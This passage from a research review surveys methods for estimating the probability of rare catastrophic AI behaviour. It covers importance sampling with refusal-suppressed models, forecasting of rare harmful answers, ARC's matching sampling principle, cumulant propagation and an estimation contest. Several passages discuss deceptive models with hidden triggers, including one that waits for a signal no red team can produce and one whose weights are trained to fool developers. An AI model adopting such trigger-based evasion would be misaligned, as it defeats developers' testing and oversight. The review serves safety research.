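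They tested this on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest of the three distributions they tried. One estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the usual prior, compared with six with a thinner-tailed Student-t prior and 11 with a Gaussian. The one failure under the usual prior disappeared with a heavier-tailed prior, and also with a prior in which extreme values tend to occur in many coordinates at once. This is only one target, but it suggests that the independence assumption still causes errors. The random walk seemed to mix well even in runs that produced severe underestimates, so the prior is more likely than poor mixing to be the cause.

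The prior can also make estimates too high, because some of the activations it allows may not correspond to any text. Like QLD, GA-AMLS models only the last step of the computation, using activations from ordinary inputs. If a hidden trigger produces activations unlike any of those, neither method has much basis for estimating the trigger's probability. Neither method yet uses interpretability in the way Open Philanthropy had hoped.

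### Rare behavior in generated text

In the 2024 benchmark the input is random, and the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, so even a fixed question can occasionally get a harmful answer. Three works estimate how often rare answers occur: one by Angell and colleagues, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), and a forum post by Pernice and Aranguri. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats both the questions and the answers as random.

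| Work | What is random | Access needed | Measured gain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed question | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | An altered, unsafe model gives the same kinds of harmful answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuations of a fixed prompt | Generated text only | Much rarer events at equal cost | A random walk has run long enough |
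| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers to a fixed prompt | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for ranking prompts | A trend between the two models stays straight |
| Jones and colleagues | Questions and answers | Token probabilities or repeated samples | Forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions | Future questions resemble the test questions |

Angell and colleagues first showed how much a single test can miss. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once when it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the questions at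 least once, even if every answer were harmless.

To estimate the rates with less compute, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version and use importance sampling to correct for the change. Each answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so the weights of long answers can vary enormously. To limit this variation, they blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch to the original model partway through an answer, after which every ratio is 1.

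Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison leaves out questions that got no harmful answers in the 10,000, so it can only check rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Some reported estimates are much lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and remain unchecked. Small changes in a question's wording also had large effects on the rate of harmful answers. On the model Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated rate of about 1 in a million, while a paraphrase had a rate of 19%.

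Dorman and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories, and looked for continuations that are unusually hard to read. Their random walk cuts a continuation at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. In the long run, it visits each continuation x in proportion to

p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where p(x) is its ordinary probability, φ(x) is its reading difficulty and λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. They run the walk with several values of λ, then reweight and combine the samples to recover the original distribution.

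The biased walks and direct sampling each used about 400 million tokens. The walks gave estimates for difficulty levels that never appeared in 4.2 million ordinary continuations. Nobody knows the true rates at those levels, and doubling the length of the walks changed some estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues therefore think the estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually. A catastrophe detector that returns 0 for almost every text can't guide the walk, so a tester would have to find a smoother substitute.

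Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe model. They use Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to stop it refusing requests, and generate each token from the mixture

α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (altered logits).

As α rises to 1, the mixture turns into the original model and complies with harmful requests less often. Once the compliance rate falls below 50%, its logarithm follows a roughly straight line when plotted against α. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, extending the line gives a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.

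They measured their thirtyfold saving by taking prompts that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts and testing how well each method could pick out those that produced some in 100,000. This doesn't test the accuracy of these rates, because a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high could still get a perfect score. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled directly from the altered model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use. If the line bends near α = 1, taking more samples won't correct the error in their method, whereas importance sampling becomes more accurate with more samples.

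Both methods need an unsafe model that misbehaves in the same way as the original, but more often. Developers can make one for harmful requests by suppressing refusals. It is much less clear how they would make one for a deceptive model whose plan and trigger they don't know.

Each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest such probability among many more questions than they have tested. For example, if the highest is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, each tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. This pattern follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, if the tail of the distribution has a particular shape, known as Gumbel. The method fits the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

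In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues later applied extreme value theory to their own estimates for whole answers, and predicted the worst cases among held-out paraphrases.

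These forecasts account for a larger number of questions only if the questions are of the same kind as those in the test set. A model that starts misbehaving in 2032 could have a negligible probability of misbehaving on every test question, and the ten highest probabilities would not help predict its behavior in 2032.

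## Theoretical obstacles, and estimates read from the weights of random networks (2025 to 2026)

ARC's original plan was to follow a model's computation through every layer, which neither QLD nor GA-AMLS does. David Matolcsi, who had spent a year at ARC, explained why he doubted this plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation* (2025). In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's post to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

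### A former researcher's objections

A rare event can depend on correlations in the world that the model's weights don't contain. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically on any prompt that is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears in two. Multiplying the three rates gives a probability of 8 in a trillion, which is far too low if the properties tend to occur together.

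According to him, ARC replies that an estimator only has to know as much as the model does. If the model's weights encode the correlation, the estimator should find it there. He thinks this is reasonable, but it means giving up on forecasting ordinary misbehavior, since a model probably has no information about how often users will provoke it. He also never learned what ARC meant by saying a model "knows" something. If ARC meant a scheming model's own estimate of the chance that its signal to act will appear, that number is in the model's reasoning on the one occasion when it makes its plan, and modeling its activations over a whole distribution of inputs would not help extract it.

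Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later gave a different answer in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Training has optimized the model's weights to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimized the outside world this way. He therefore thinks it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model doesn't rely on samples. ARC had spent very little time on this part of the problem.

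An inaccurate estimate could still be useful if developers only want to lower it in training. An attacker would search for input distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developers would train the model to reduce that estimate. Matolcsi likes this idea when the tools are simple, but he expects the attacker's task in ARC's version to be very hard. Every input in the distribution has to look realistic, and the attacker has to guess that the model might misbehave on some of them without being able to identify one. The estimate must also remain reliable under training, or training may lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

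Matolcsi also points out, as Xu had already conceded, that a deceptive model could wait for a signal no red team can produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center later wrote that the attacker may need distributions from which nobody can feasibly draw a sample. For instance, a formula can define an input that contains the factors even if nobody can compute them. Matolcsi knew of no method for making estimates over such distributions.

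His greatest worry is that the estimates may be impossible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. ARC's usual reply, which applies here too, is that its estimates only need to be as good as the model's own knowledge.

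### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does at the same cost. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that this is always possible. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let its input have two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a catastrophe, M includes the detector, so its average output is the probability of catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, such that for any tolerance ε, G runs in time

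O(Time(M)/ε²)

and its error satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

The explanation is extra information about the network's structure, and its length must be at most proportional to the number of weights. G must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. The two bounds are the running time and the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, up to a constant factor in the time.

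Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 10,000 runs, the error bound allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, some 300 times the true probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

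The context c prevents the explanation from containing the average output for the estimator to copy. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c, and the estimator then has to give the right average for a random c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, too many to write down. The principle requires accuracy only on average over c, because some values of c could encode a complicated program, and an explanation that doesn't depend on c can't explain every such program.

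ARC's intuition is that any surprising average has a cause that an estimator can use. For example, suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first 10 bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

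"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average of 0 for a function of n bits, but the function returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the observed value for the 100 checked inputs and the heuristic value of 0 for the rest. Winer adds that the rule also applies to parts of the network, and that an estimator may choose at random what to check.

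ARC spent about six months looking for a formal substitute for the matching sampling principle. The squared error of sampling with N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling, enough to make the sum finite. If so, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this purely formal property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, and makes the main version very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC considers it only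 slight evidence against that principle.

An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so in the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the weights develop. This algorithm has access to the same random choices as training and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error bound now holds on average over training runs. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

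### Cumulant propagation

ARC started with networks that need no explanation because their weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate linear maps with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. It estimates a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input.

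Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the covariance propagation that Xu had described. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order ones. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure correlations among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss, and they are zero for a Gaussian. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
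2. At each linear map, it updates the cumulants exactly. For a weight matrix W, the means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with more copies of W.
3. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the function with a polynomial that fits it well for a Gaussian with the neuron's estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives approximate cumulants for the outputs.
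4. After the last layer, it returns the means.

Much of the accuracy depends on a detail in the third step. If two neurons receive standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a wide random network, different neurons are weakly correlated. With 256 neurons per layer, a typical ρ is about 0.06, so the second term is 2% of the first and the method can safely drop the later terms. The variance of a single neuron is the case ρ = 1, where the two terms add up to 0.330 but the true value is 0.341. That error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for K = 2 they compute the Gaussian variances exactly. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width. With both in place,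 the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

### Results on random networks

One run through a layer of width n takes about n² operations, so sampling to a squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in about n/ε² operations by storing the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form.

The theorem applies on average over random Gaussian weights, for a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows. It applies only when the required precision is high, with ε² at most about 1/n². At width 256, this is the precision of at least 65,536 samples. But ε² can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the researchers expect it to extend to others such as ReLU. The theorem doesn't give the width at which the method starts to beat sampling.

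They then tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for the same squared error. With four, the reduction was usually 10- to 100-fold, and sometimes larger. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

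These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling. A small share of its operations took up most of that time, and ARC had not seriously tried to optimize the code.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer networks with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Their method used third-order cumulants and about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs can't reliably measure a probability below about 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, 100 times below that limit. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the limit.

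This is the most direct evidence that propagating probabilities through several layers can estimate the chance of events too rare to sample. However, the event was unusually easy to model. The input to the threshold is a weighted sum of 256 activations. In a random network this sum is close to Gaussian, so a few corrections describe its tail well. In a trained network with a hidden trigger, the tail could have a very different shape.

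Cumulant propagation can also guide training, because its estimates change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 by lowering the estimated difference between them, without sampling any inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the student's weights are no longer random once training begins.

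ARC also has estimators that compete with sampling on random problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three such problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no learned parameters, so they don't require an explanation.

### Why training breaks the method

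Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the activations are nearly Gaussian and the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order correlations important. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1, and the third always equals the product of the other two, which are random and independent. All the means and covariances are zero, so an estimator that tracks only those would put the average product of the three outputs at 0, when the product is always 1. Third-order cumulants would capture this dependence, but training could create a similar one among 20 neurons, and a layer of width 256 contains more than 10²⁹ groups of that size.

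*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes giving the estimator "advice" (another name for the explanation) about which correlations to track. An algorithm would update the advice at every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has done part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

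The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would be a kind of compression, since a regularity that misleads an estimator should also make the weights easier to describe. ARC doesn't think the idea works as stated. For example, a network might scramble its own weights with a function that nobody can reverse, and the structure that matters might be in the scrambled result.

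Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were disguised in this way, Winer argues, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC wants to record the structure as training creates it. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag". In late 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained.

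### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, cumulant propagation gets worse with depth. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) invited the public to improve on the method. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd ran the contest with ARC, and its *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) defines the score as the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

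The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. The organizers raised the number of layers to 32 for Phase 1, the first main round (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the public write-ups, reports that one team found the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Errors in the estimated means built up because they did not fade from layer to layer.

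The sampling methods also used the networks' structure. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams used the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced directions instead of random ones. Another team used a quick Gaussian estimate to find neurons that are almost always on or off, then used its samples mainly on the rest. The census covers only methods that contestants chose to publish. The leaders published nothing, and their squared errors were roughly 100 times smaller than the best in the write-ups.

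For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 16 hidden layers of width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation clearly beat sampling. The organizers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd did not appear to have published the results by early December.

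The contest tested estimates of average activations, for which sampling works well, rather than estimates of rare-event probabilities. In ARC's own tests, the advantage of cumulant propagation grew as events became rarer, so the success of sampling in Phase 1 doesn't show that it would also win on rare events. The difficulty with deep networks still matters for rare events, because an error in a neuron's estimated mean also shifts the estimated probability of extreme values.

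### ARC's plans

According to Winer, ARC plans to monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. Since the counterexample to its stronger conjecture, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure for using more capable AI systems. It had worked on the conjecture for about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake because AI would probably soon be able to settle such a formal problem anyway.

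Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) says that the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to hold, is that every computational phenomenon, including the behavior of a neural network, has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a process like training could do both. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
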